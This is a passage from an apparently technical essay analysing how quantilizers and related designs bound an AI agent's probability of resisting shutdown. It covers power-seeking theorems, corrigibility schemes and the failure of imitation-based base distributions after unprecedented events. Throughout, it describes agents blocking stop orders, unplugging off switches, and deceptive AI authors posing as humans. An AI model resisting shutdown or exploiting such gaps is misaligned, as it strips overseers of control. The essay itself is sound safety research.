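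The agent gets this benefit only if it keeps to the policy it first drew. If it draws a new policy every morning for five days, the probability of a plan that takes one step each day can again be multiplied by 100,000. If it draws again when it receives a stop order, it is in the same position as the agent that always resisted. An agent that keeps to one policy can still respond to events, because a policy includes responses, but it can't use what it learns to choose a better policy partway through.

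The limit on how many orders the agent blocks can also be looser if the agent's work affects how often it receives them. Suppose people receive a stop order in 1% of runs and block one order in 1,000. They block an order in one run in 100,000, so the agent with q = 0.1 does so in at most one run in 10,000. If the agent's runs go so smoothly that operators order a stop in only one run in 1,000, this limit still allows it to block up to 10% of the orders it receives.

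### Many policies that exploit the same error

All of this relies on a base distribution of policies under which resistance is rare. The agent of Everitt and colleagues has no human behaviour to copy. In its simple version, it picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ and stays there, so it makes only one draw for the whole run.

The proof assumes that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states meet any threshold δ. If a fraction ε of all states are corrupt, meaning that their observed reward is false, and in the worst case all of these meet the threshold and are really worth nothing, the agent's average true reward is at least

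δ × (1 − ε/(1 − δ)).

A higher threshold raises the reward in the uncorrupted states but leaves fewer of them, so corrupt states can make up a larger share of those that remain. At the best threshold, 1 − √ε, the agent loses at most 1 − (1 − √ε)² in reward per step compared with an agent that knows the true rewards. This limit rises from about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt to 0.19 when 1% are.

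In most real tasks, an agent can't stay in one state, so it has to choose a policy rather than a state. Everitt and colleagues show that picking at random among high-scoring policies may then give no protection. If there are many ways to reach and leave one corrupt state, most of the high-scoring policies may get their reward from that state, and the random draw only decides which route the agent takes to it. A state in which nobody can stop the agent could well be such a state, since it would let many different policies go on earning reward.

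Their general agent therefore makes sure that different policies get their reward from different states. It calculates the value of every policy and forms groups of states that do not overlap. Each group supports one policy, which earns an average observed reward of at least δ from that group, and every state in the group contributes at least an equal share of δ. The agent then picks a state at random from all the groups combined and follows the policy that state's group supports. A policy supported by ten states is ten times as likely to be chosen as one supported by a single state. This makes sense because all ten states would have to be corrupt for the policy to earn nothing.

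If the groups contain N states in total and at most m states are corrupt, the agent loses at most 1 − δ(1 − m/N) per step. With δ = 0.6, N = 50 and m = 1, this bound is about 0.41, of which 0.4 comes from the low threshold δ. An agent that spends four fifths of its time travelling between rewarding states, earning nothing on the way, can't have a δ above 0.2, so its bound is at least 0.8. Everitt and colleagues call the general agent unsuitable for practical use because of the data, memory and computation it needs.

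Neither proof covers a permanent shutdown. The simple version assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, but an agent that is permanently off can't leave that state. The general version assumes that the share of time a policy spends in each state doesn't depend on where the agent starts. That is false if a policy could keep a running agent running but couldn't restart one that is off. The results could apply to temporary pauses, after which the agent resumes work.

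### Limiting the time spent in each state

The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy developed a method called quantilal control, which reintroduces human behaviour and limits how much time the agent spends in each state. It applies to a finite *Markov decision process*, a standard model of step-by-step decisions with a finite number of states and actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a known reward, and later rewards may be discounted, meaning they count for less than earlier ones.

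The person's behaviour provides a reference policy. Each state also carries a hidden penalty of zero or more, and the method assumes only that the average penalty under the reference policy is at most 1. The agent then chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, as if an opponent who knew that policy would set the penalties. The opponent's best reply is to put the entire penalty on the state whose share of the agent's time is largest compared with its share of the person's time. The agent therefore maximizes

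average reward − η × (largest ratio of the agent's time in a state to the person's),

where both the average and the shares of time include the discounting, and η is a weight that the designers choose. With η = 0.05, the agent will let the largest ratio rise from 10 to 12 only if this adds at least 0.1 to its average reward. It will never enter a state that the person never visits, since the ratio would be infinite.

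This limit holds no matter which route the agent takes to a state or how many steps it takes to get there. If the person spends one ten-millionth of the time in a state where nobody can stop the agent, and the largest ratio is 10, the agent spends at most one millionth of its time there.

The method also limits how long an agent keeps working after a stop order, which a limit on single choices does not. Suppose the model has a state for working after a stop order, and people spend 0.01% of their time in it, or about one minute a week. With little discounting and a ratio of 10, the agent would spend at most about ten minutes a week in that state on average. An operator may find this limit more useful than the probability that the agent doesn't stop at once.

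With discounting, however, the agent can block shutdown more often than people do by waiting until late in a run. If people who block do so at the start, and the agent blocks only when 1% of the discounted time remains, it can block 100 times as often without spending a larger share of its discounted time with shutdown blocked. Designers can prevent this by making the current time part of the state, but this requires many more states.

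Quantilal control is not much harder to compute than ordinary planning. If each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before (geometric discounting), the agent can use a single policy that depends only on its current state, although it may have to choose randomly between actions. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

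The main obstacle for an agent that works for days is the number of states. The penalty can depend only on the current state, so if the harm lies in a combination of earlier steps, the state has to record those steps. Recording 30 yes-or-no facts about the past can multiply the number of states by about a billion, and the designers have to know in advance which facts matter. The method also requires a complete model of how the world responds to the agent's actions and accurate estimates of how much time people spend in each state, including states they rarely visit.

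## Whether theorems about power-seeking and shutdown cover quantilizers

A quantilizer resists shutdown with probability at most p/q, however highly resisting scores. Other theorems seem to conflict with this bound because they imply that agents with most goals will avoid shutdown. One explicitly covers quantilizers, but only those with a uniform base distribution over outcomes.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

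Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, study how an agent's choices change when its goal changes. They call a way of choosing *retargetable* if swapping the values of outcomes can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose an agent can shut down, finish a report or sort an archive, and that the last two require it to keep running. The outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximizer shuts down if shutting down is worth 10, but it finishes the report if that value is swapped with the report's, or sorts the archive if it is swapped with the archive's.

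Each way of making shutdown best therefore has two counterparts that make staying on best. Of the six assignments (permutations) of the three values, two favour shutdown and four favour staying on. The general theorem is that if every score favouring shutdown has n such counterparts, and no two different swaps ever produce the same counterpart, then at least n times as many permutations favour staying on as favour shutdown. If staying on allows 500 outcomes and shutdown is only one, n is 500.

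The result holds for maximizers, for agents that minimize utility, and for quantilizers with any q whose base distribution gives every outcome the same probability. With three equally likely outcomes and q = 1/3, the quantilizer keeps only the best one, so it stays on under four of the six permutations, as a maximizer does.

Part of this tendency does not depend on the score. At q = 1, the same quantilizer ignores its score and still stays on two thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require it to be running. With 1,000 such outcomes, it would stay on 99.9% of the time. These figures assume a uniform distribution over outcomes, which is a poor model of someone who has just received a stop order.

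### What changes when the base distribution favours shutdown

Suppose instead that the base distribution gives shutdown a probability of 98% and each of the other two outcomes 1%. The table shows how often the quantilizer stays on. Each row covers two of the six permutations.

| Shutdown's rank by score | Uniform base, q = 1/3 | 98% shutdown, q = 0.5 | 98% shutdown, q = 0.03 | 98% shutdown, q = 0.01 |
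|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 100% | 2% | 33% | 100% |
| Last | 100% | 4% | 67% | 100% |

At q = 0.5 the agent stays on at most 4% of the time, even under the permutations that make shutdown the worst outcome. At q = 0.03 two of the six permutations favour staying on. At q = 0.01 four of the six do again, because a single outcome with a base probability of 1% is enough to fill the kept fraction.

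The proof fails for this base distribution because swapping the values of two outcomes no longer swaps their probabilities. In the uniform case, giving the report shutdown's value also gives it shutdown's probability. Here, shutdown's probability stays at 98% whatever its value. Turner conjectured that the result extends to other base distributions that give enough probability to the larger set of outcomes. In this example, "enough" means that each outcome that needs the agent running must have a base probability greater than q/2.

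The cap is the same however many outcomes there are. If 1,000 outcomes share the 2%, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 still stays on at most 4% of the time. At smaller q, the number of outcomes does affect how many permutations make staying on more likely than shutting down. With 1,000 outcomes, about 75% of permutations do so at q = 0.01 and about 97% at q = 0.001.

### Random outcomes and random actions

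A uniform distribution over outcomes is also very different from a uniform distribution over actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare it to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Their example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose every action except climbing down the ladder is fatal. An agent that picks an action at random survives one time in five. An agent that picks a reachable final screen at random will nearly always climb down, because nearly all of those screens can be reached only that way.

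How often random actions defeat a stop order depends on what stopping involves. If the operators can cut the power, and preventing this takes five correct steps with ten options at each, random actions prevent it once in 100,000 times. A quantilizer that samples whole sequences of actions from this distribution with q = 0.1 prevents it at most once in 10,000 times. If the agent has to stop itself by issuing one particular command out of ten, random actions make it carry on 90% of the time. Neither case supports a general claim about quantilizers.

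Turner has also pointed out that changing a utility function can't retarget an imitator, because it does what people do regardless of how outcomes are valued. The same is true of a quantilizer with q = 1, but quantilizers become easier to retarget as q falls. This looks like a serious problem because Turner and Tadepalli expect more impressive algorithms to be more retargetable, since much of an agent's usefulness comes from being easy to direct at many different tasks.

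A quantilizer can be hard to retarget away from shutdown even if it is easy to retarget between tasks. Suppose that, without a stop order, people finish the report half the time and sort the archive the other half. With q = 0.5, the score then fully determines which task the agent does. If a stop order arrives and 98% of people would stop, the same agent with the same q stays on at most 4% of the time. The theorem for uniform distributions doesn't cover this agent, because how much the score can change its behavior depends on what people do in each situation.

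### Thorstad's objections to the counting argument

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, questions whether such counts predict anything. The paper mainly criticizes an earlier theorem by Turner and colleagues about maximizers, on which the 2022 result builds. An agent acts on the score it has, regardless of how many permutations of that score would have made it act differently. The count is relevant to real agents only if designers could easily have produced one of the permuted scores by mistake, and the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. Thorstad gives the example of someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Under most permutations of the correct moral values, helping is not the best option, but this is no reason to expect a decent person not to help.

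Turner had earlier argued that the more ways there are for designers to get a goal wrong, the more likely it is that they did, which could serve as a reply. This would be convincing if mistakes resembled random swaps, but they probably don't, since designers test their agents and would notice one that preferred sorting archives to everything else. The worry about shutdown doesn't depend on this kind of counting, though, because almost any unfinished task gives an agent a reason to keep running.

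Some of Thorstad's other objections matter less here. One is that the theorems show at most that agents will avoid shutdown, which is far from showing that they will disempower humanity. This is a good objection to arguments about human extinction, but the question here is only whether quantilizers avoid shutdown. Another is that the models treat agents as clever enough to overpower people but too simple to consider why they should stop.

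Thorstad also presents a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most goals favour going there. Defenders could accept this, but then designers have an easy way to retire an agent. Or defenders could say that a sensible agent would see Dreamland's states as much the same and value them alike, but then the number of states was never a good guide to behaviour.

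The dilemma applies to uniform base distributions. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes, 98 in Dreamland and two outside it. If an agent values all 98 alike, they count as a single outcome with 98% of the base probability, as in the table. If it values them differently, its favourite outcome is in Dreamland under most permutations. How an agent with a very small q behaves therefore depends on how it values the 98 states. With q = 0.5, the agent stays out of Dreamland at most 4% of the time in either case, because the limit is the total base probability of staying out (2%) divided by q.

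A related theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar takes training into account. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have done well in training. When one of these functions favours shutdown in an unfamiliar situation, its reward for shutdown can be swapped with its reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. Shutdown is then no longer the best choice for an agent that discounts the future only slightly. If there are many such states, the agent is very unlikely to favour shutdown.

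Thorstad rejects the assumption that the reward functions are equally likely, since a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. A quantilizer's cap holds no matter which of these functions turns out to be its score. But if the agent also learned its base distribution from examples, that distribution may be wrong in the same unfamiliar situations.

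### Which of Thornley's conditions a quantilizer breaks

Thornley's theorems derive what an agent will do about a shutdown button from conditions on its preferences, rather than by counting goals. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. In the basic version, these choices affect only the probability of a press, which might be 50%, 10% and 90% respectively.

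The first theorem shows that an agent that prefers the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers it pressed will reliably try to cause it. The second shows that an agent with many preferences between runs of equal length must also have many between runs of different lengths. Suppose an agent can find zero to five facts in a short run or a long one, and among runs of the same length it prefers finding more facts to finding fewer. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other, so it cares whether someone presses the button.

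The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to avoid shutdown. An agent patient enough to give up 50 facts today for 101 tomorrow will also give up 50 facts today to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding those 101, and more patient agents will give up more. The table lists the conditions behind the three theorems and whether a quantilizer that ranks actions by expected utility meets them.

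| Condition | Theorems | Does the quantilizer's ranking meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| The preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| Preferences are transitive | 1, 2, 3 | Yes |
| The agent can compare any two prospects (completeness) | 2, 3 | Yes |
| A higher chance of the preferred result is better | 1 | Yes |
| Moving probability between equally good prospects makes no difference | 1 | Yes |
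| The agent predicts its next choice and plans accordingly | 1 | If it models its own choices correctly |
| Trying to manipulate the button doesn't matter in itself | 1 | Depends on the score |
| Only the utility at each step and the time of shutdown matter | 3 | Depends on the score |
| The agent will give up some utility now for more later | 3 | Depends on the score, but useful long-term work requires it |

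A quantilizer can therefore meet every listed condition, but it violates an assumption in Thornley's general framework, that an agent never takes an action if it strictly prefers another available one. Quantilizers routinely take such actions. The second and third theorems still apply to the quantilizer's ranking, since they describe preferences. The first theorem also describes behaviour, and its conclusion that the agent will "reliably" prevent the button press no longer follows.

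Suppose people leave the shutdown button alone 99.8% of the time, try to prevent a press 0.1% of the time, and try to cause one 0.1% of the time. A quantilizer that wants to keep running ranks preventing a press first, leaving the button alone second, and causing a press last. With q = 0.1, it tries to prevent a press 1% of the time and otherwise leaves the button alone. With q = 0.001, it always tries to prevent a press, and Thornley's first theorem describes its behaviour correctly. The framework's assumption fails for this choice only when q exceeds the base probability of the top-ranked action, which is 0.001 here.

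A quantilizer also responds differently to what it would lose by preventing the press. If preventing the press ranks first, the agent with q = 0.1 does so 1% of the time, whether it loses one fact or 50. A larger loss makes no difference until it moves prevention down the ranking. Designers who hope to deter a quantilizer by making the button harder to reach would do better to ask whether the difficulty deters people, because that would lower the base rate.

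Thornley doubts that designers can get around the theorems by training an aversion to manipulating the shutdown button. An agent that learns not to block access to the button may still mislead its operators, build a decoy button or recruit another agent, and an aversion that holds in training may fail when the agent sees an unusually large opportunity. A large opportunity can't overcome a quantilizer's restraint, because that restraint doesn't come from a learned aversion, but it does depend on people rarely using any of these methods.

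Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out what an agent learns from a request to stop. A dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent that cares about people's wishes would treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on could do harm, and might then prefer to stop. In a quantilizer, this reaction can come from the score or from the base distribution, since people usually treat such a request as a reason to stop. The base distribution can have this effect even if the score ignores people's wishes, but it only limits the probability of resisting to at most p/q.

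### Designs that try to remove the reason to resist

Other designs change an agent's preferences rather than limit how often it acts on them. If they work, the agent can choose the best available action and still have no reason to resist shutdown, which would be better than resisting rarely. A quantilizer might also be able to use such preferences as its score.

#### Having no preference about how long to run

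Thornley's own approach gives up completeness. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it never prefers a longer run to a shorter one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents towards having such preferences in gridworlds where the agents collect coins. The reward encourages an agent to collect as many coins as it can given the run's length, and to make every possible length equally likely. The trained agents came close to the best possible results on both measures.

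Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. In one example, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. A fully trained agent presses it half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring, so the loss has no upper limit. Hudson worries that an agent that chooses as if it couldn't affect the length of its run may give great weight to what would happen in a very unlikely case, and either perform badly or resist shutdown after all.

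A quantilizer can't use these preferences directly as a score, because it has to rank runs of all lengths together. But it could first draw a length from the base distribution, then quantilize among the actions that lead to a run of that length. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses to a stop order, 900 people comply, 99 carry on and one blocks the order. An ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1 never complied. If carrying on and blocking lead to equally long runs, the two-stage version complies 90% of the time, carries on 9% of the time and blocks 1% of the time. No action becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution, and the total rate of resistance stays at the human rate. The method works only if each action determines how long the run will be, but many actions only change the probabilities of different lengths.

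#### Scoring actions as if updates could be refused for free

Hudson's *corrigibility transformation* turns an ordinary goal into one that accepts changes and shutdown. It has three steps:

1. Give the agent a free option to refuse any update, including shutdown, whenever it acts.
2. Score each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent used that option.
3. Pay this score immediately, whether or not the agent refuses, and add a small bonus if it accepts.

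Suppose a plan is worth 10, and unplugging the off switch first would lower the score by 1. Since the agent could have refused shutdown without losing any points, unplugging the switch gains nothing and leaves it with a score of 9. If accepting updates earns a bonus of 0.5, carrying out the plan and accepting them scores 10.5, more than any alternative. Hudson proves that, under certain conditions on the goal and the environment, the best actions for the new goal don't avoid updates and perform no worse while nobody requests one. In a gridworld with legitimate and illegitimate shutdown signals, agents trained this way usually disabled the illegitimate signals and left the legitimate ones working, which agents trained in four other ways almost never did.

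The proof covers only the best actions, but a quantilizer also takes others. Suppose people choose a good plan, worth 10, 5% of the time and an ordinary plan, worth 6, 94.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% of the time, they unplug the switch before carrying out the good plan, and this combination is worth 9. A maximizer never unplugs the switch. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 does so 1% of the time, because unplugging the switch first still scores higher than the ordinary plan. This is the maximum possible, p/q, so the transformed score has given no extra protection against blocking. At q = 0.05, the agent takes only the good plan and never unplugs the switch, so a smaller q is safer here, contrary to the usual advice.

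A quantilizer may also need a larger bonus than a maximizer, for which any positive bonus is enough because it only has to break a tie. Suppose people choose the good plan 5% of the time and the ordinary plan 95% of the time, and refuse updates 10% of the time with either plan. With a bonus of 0.5, the good plan with refusal (10) still outranks the ordinary plan with acceptance (6.5), so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 refuses updates 5% of the time. With any bonus above 4, every option that accepts updates outranks every option that refuses them, so the agent never refuses. A larger bonus doesn't give the agent a reason to provoke updates, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept them, whether or not one arrives.

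#### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with another impossibility result for maximizers. No single reward function can meet all five demands of Soares and colleagues in every environment where the agent can switch itself off, rewire its own reward, or reach disastrous states wrongly scored as good by its reward function. The result doesn't cover quantilizers, which would be at most 1/q times as likely to rewire their reward as an agent that samples from the base distribution.

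Nayebi's remedy is to score an assistant separately on five things. In order of weight, they are deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the other four can make up for a failure to defer. In the basic model, the assistant can disable the switch and act, wait for a human to approve or stop the action, or switch itself off. Waiting earns +1 for deference, and each of the other two options earns −1. Nayebi proves that the best policy then always waits, tells the truth and avoids irreversible effects, and does the task as well as these limits allow.

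A quantilizer can use this score, and the gaps between the weights help it more than Hudson's small bonus does. With weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and task performance scored between −1 and 1, the worst way of waiting scores 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1 if waiting leaves the switch working. The best alternative scores −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. Every way of waiting therefore ranks above every alternative, so if people wait 90% of the time, a quantilizer with any q up to 0.9 always waits.

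The ranking gives a much better guarantee here than Nayebi's own theorem about imperfect agents. That theorem limits the probability of failure to a constant times the sum of the agent's average shortfall from the best possible score and four times the largest error in its learned score. With the weights above, the constant is at least 7/3, so an average shortfall of 0.5 pushes the bound above 1 and makes it useless. A quantilizer falls short by design, mostly because it does the task in ordinary ways, but the bound allows for the possibility that all of the shortfall comes from unsafe behaviour.

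Quantilizing could help with the second error. The bound uses the largest error over everything that might happen, so a single large error can make it useless. If the learned score treats some obscure way of disabling the switch as waiting, and that action also helps with the task, a maximizer may choose it every time. This is another form of Thornley's worry about incomplete aversions. A quantilizer would still cap the probability of that action.

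The two protections put opposite limits on q. Here, q must be at most 0.9 for the ranking to rule out the kinds of resistance that the score recognizes. If people use unrecognized kinds once in 10,000 times, q must be at least 0.1 for the cap to keep their probability at or below one in 1,000. Any q from 0.1 to 0.9 satisfies both limits. If people used unrecognized kinds more than nine times in 10,000, no q would satisfy both.

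## When the base distribution is a learned model of people

The limit of p/q depends on how often people do something, and nobody can write down the probability of every action a person might take in every situation. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests instead training a model on human writing, prompting it to describe how a good person would carry out a task, and quantilizing over the answers. This model is an *imitator*, a learned model that predicts what a person would do and serves as the base distribution.

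The quantilizer takes each action at most 1/q times as often as the imitator would, but that may be far more than 1/q times as often as a person would. Suppose people block a stop order once in 10,000 times, but the imitator blocks it once in 500. With q = 0.1, the agent can block up to 2% of the time, whereas an accurate imitator would limit it to 0.1%.

### Why a good imitator can be wrong about rare acts

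Training penalizes an imitator heavily for assigning a low probability to things people often do, but hardly at all for assigning a small probability to things they never do. Suppose people never block a stop order and the imitator assigns blocking a probability of 1%. The KL divergence of people's behavior from the imitator's predictions is then only about 0.015 bits per order, which a test of accuracy would barely detect. Yet a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks blocking first would block every time.

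Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, make this point with Bernoulli distributions, which have only two outcomes. A trusted person never takes some action, the imitator takes it with a small probability, and a trained agent behaves exactly like the imitator. With a probability of 1%, the divergences are:

| Comparison | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Person from imitator | 0.015 bits |
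| Agent from imitator | 0 bits |
| Agent from person | Infinite |

The third figure is infinite because the agent sometimes does something the person never does. Designers can make the first two as small as they like without changing the third, so keeping an agent close to a good imitator doesn't guarantee that it stays close to the person.

More data reduces the error, but slowly for rare acts. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened before, the estimated probability of blocking is 1 in 1,002 after 1,000 stop orders with no blocking. If the designers want q = 0.01 and will tolerate blocking once in 1,000 orders, they need an estimate of 1 in 100,000, which takes about 100,000 recorded orders with no blocking.

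Errors can also grow once the imitator starts to act. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for some tasks with continuous actions, such as steering, a simple imitator makes exponentially larger errors in use than in training, even if the system it controls is stable.

### What an imitator has to allow for after something new

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns a *Bayesian imitator*, which averages the predictions of many candidate models of a person, weighting each by how well it has predicted the person so far. The candidates are all the programs that could generate behaviour. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 1/2ⁿ, so simple programs start with more weight. Nobody could run such an imitator in full, but it is a standard ideal of careful prediction.

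The agent tries to maximize a score while keeping its KL divergence from this imitator below a limit. Developers train many language models in a similar way, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The argument runs as follows:

1. Choose an event that has a short description and has never happened before, either in the training data or since.
2. Take any candidate program. Write a second program that behaves identically until the event happens and then switches to a policy with a nearly maximal score.
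3. The second program is longer by at most some number of bits, D. These bits describe the event, the score, the level of score to aim for, and a search for a policy that reaches it.
4. The second program therefore starts with at least 1/2ᴰ times the weight of the first.
5. Both programs have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data has changed this ratio.
6. When the event happens, the switching programs together hold at least 1/2ᴰ of the total weight. An agent can therefore adopt the high-scoring policy at a cost of at most D bits of KL divergence, however long it then follows that policy.

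The result holds even if the people in the training data would never behave this way. The training data doesn't rule out a sudden change in behavior after the event, so the imitator still assigns that change a small probability, which the agent exploits. The agent can imitate people until the event without using any of its allowed deviation from the base distribution, then use all of it to make the switch.

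This matters for shutdown if people can put a high score at risk by switching the agent off. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the maximum reward permanently only by thwarting human control and setting its own reward. Adding up rewards takes a very short program, so describing the score adds little to D. The target score's contribution is harder to assess, because describing the target also involves the probability that the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. Adjusting the target can make this number simple, but may lower the score.

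New events become harder to describe as the data grow, but extremely slowly. Proposition 2 in the same paper states that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the passage of time. For example, an agent that has taken 999,999 steps is about to take its millionth, which is new and easy to describe. Moving from a million steps to a trillion adds only a bit or two to the description of the next power of ten.

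The proposition allows the event to come at any later time, so the simplest one may occur long after the agent has stopped operating. Still, simple surprises are common in practice. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### How much of this applies to quantilizers

Cohen and colleagues describe quantilization as closely related to KL penalties, but their theorem covers only the penalties. Its consequence for quantilizers is an inference from step 6. If the imitator gives a score-maximizing policy a weight of 1/2ᴰ, a quantilizer follows that policy with probability at most 1/2ᴰ divided by q. When q is 1/2ᴰ or smaller, this limit is at least 1, so it doesn't constrain the probability.

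Suppose D is 20 bits, so the weight is about one in a million. The table compares a quantilizer that ranks this policy first with an agent whose KL divergence is limited to the same number of bits. Each agent draws one policy after the event.

| q | Bits | Quantilizer follows the policy | KL-limited agent can follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1 in 105,000 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 1 in 10,500 | 38% |
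| 0.001 | 10 | 1 in 1,050 | 55% |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 1 in 105 | 71% |
| About 0.000001 | 20 | Always | Always |

The theorem is therefore a much more serious problem for KL penalties than for quantilizers of moderate size. As with single actions, only the quantilizer's limit stops the agent from concentrating its whole allowance on one unlikely policy. Limiting total variation distance, another measure of the difference between distributions, would be worse than either. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent limited this way raises the probability only of actions with the highest expected score, even if the imitator is perfect.

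The value of D is unknown and depends on the programming language. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part small, since it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But a hundred characters of ordinary code can take 800 bits, and at D = 200 the weight would be about 10⁻⁶⁰, far below any q that designers could use. Real language models, however, may give simple behaviour more weight than this suggests. In an experiment by the same researchers, a total allowance of about 29 bits let an agent playing a teacher stay mostly silent.

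With q = 0.01, quantilizing can raise an option's probability by a factor of up to 100, or about 6.6 bits. An agent that draws one policy for the whole run gets this increase once, but an agent that quantilizes every action gets it at each decision, for up to 26.6 bits over four decisions. Whether that is enough to reach a policy with a probability of 2^-20 (20 bits) under the imitator depends on how the improbability is divided among the actions. If the first action after the event reveals the switch, that action alone has a probability of 2^-20, and the agent takes it only about once in 10,000 times. If the improbability is divided evenly among four actions, the imitator gives each a probability of 1 in 32. That is more than q, so the agent takes all four every time if each ranks first.

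### Whether a first shutdown order is unprecedented

People have often been ordered to stop working, and in the records used to train an imitator, most of them complied. The first few cases of compliance nearly rule out a candidate program that predicts people start resisting as soon as any stop order arrives.

But those records include no case of a system about to be shut down permanently. The first order to do so has not yet been given, so compliance with ordinary orders is no evidence against a program that behaves differently only when that order comes. People who read the records would probably expect the system to comply with that order too. The imitator would probably also put most of its weight on programs that comply, because a program that treats all orders alike is simpler than one with an exception. The theorem guarantees only that some weight remains on programs with such an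 exception.

Designers can reduce this weight by rehearsing permanent shutdown with human demonstrators. A program that resists only real shutdown orders then needs extra code to recognize rehearsals, and every ten extra bits cut its starting weight by a factor of about 1,000. But rehearsals add little protection if they are easy to recognize.

Even perfect rehearsals of shutdown would not rule out a program that imitates people until some other unprecedented event, such as the millionth step or the first day of a new year, and then switches to maximizing. The program would resist any shutdown order after the switch, and no earlier rehearsal would provide evidence against it. The imitator's base rate of resistance can therefore change after an event unrelated to shutdown.

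### When the likeliest author is an AI

A model that imitates human text may also imitate something other than a person. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world given the text before it. If a prompt calls for exceptionally good work, the most likely author of such work may be an AI. An exceptionally strong game of chess most likely came from human players in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer.

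They found an early sign of this in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model. The model wrote an ordinary essay under the title "The future of AI". When they had it predict the author at the end of the essay, it named an AI as the writer. The model's further training after it learned to predict text may have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

Quantilizing makes the problem worse because it selects for high scores. Suppose the imitator attributes one answer in 1,000 to an AI author, and these answers always score highest. The quantilizer picks one of them 1% of the time with q = 0.1, 10% of the time with q = 0.01, and every time with q = 0.001. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a deceptive AI posing as an extremely capable and well-meaning human biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is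 more powerful.

A commenter on the post replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other powerful agents, not to make text generators safer. This is fair, but the same commenter considers an unsafe training distribution a bigger problem than the statistical trade-off between power and safety. Even a few imagined AI authors can make the imitator much more likely to block shutdown. If people block one shutdown order in 10,000, the imagined AI authors block half of them, and one author in 1,000 is an AI, the imitator blocks about 6 orders in 10,000. At q = 0.1, this raises the limit on the quantilizer's rate of blocking from 0.1% to 0.6%.

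Hubinger and colleagues consider several remedies. Designers could remove AI-written text from the training data, but they might miss some, and a powerful AI could persuade people to write text that serves its goals. Designers could also prompt the model with a world in which advanced AI is unlikely, for example because a disaster has destroyed the computer chip factories, but this can fail if the prompt is too unlikely. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hostile AI already existing that can fake any evidence. If the prompt describes something less likely than that, the model will more likely than not produce what that AI would write.

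Their simplest remedy is for designers to make their requests gradually more ambitious and stop when the results no longer improve, since asking for more than the model can do adds risk without adding ability. For a quantilizer, this means lowering q only while the work keeps improving, and keeping q well above the share of answers that might come from an AI author.

In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) suspect that power-seeking by the characters a plain language model imitates is less dangerous than power-seeking by a language model built into a larger system that plans and acts. The characters mostly copy human ways of seeking power and have no reason to check whether their world is real. This reassurance is weaker for a quantilizer, which selects among the characters' plans by how well they would work, possibly in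 the real world.

Recent work suggests that designers can influence which characters a model imitates. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs noticeably increased misaligned behaviour, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Further training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. The scores don't measure the base rate of blocking a stop order, but they show that text about AIs can change how an imitator behaves even if real people behave the same as before.

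In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that language models first learn to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If this is right, a quantilizer built on a finished assistant samples from that character's behaviour. Its designers would need to measure how often the Assistant resists a stop order, because how often people do so would be only indirect evidence.

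### Imitators that ask for help

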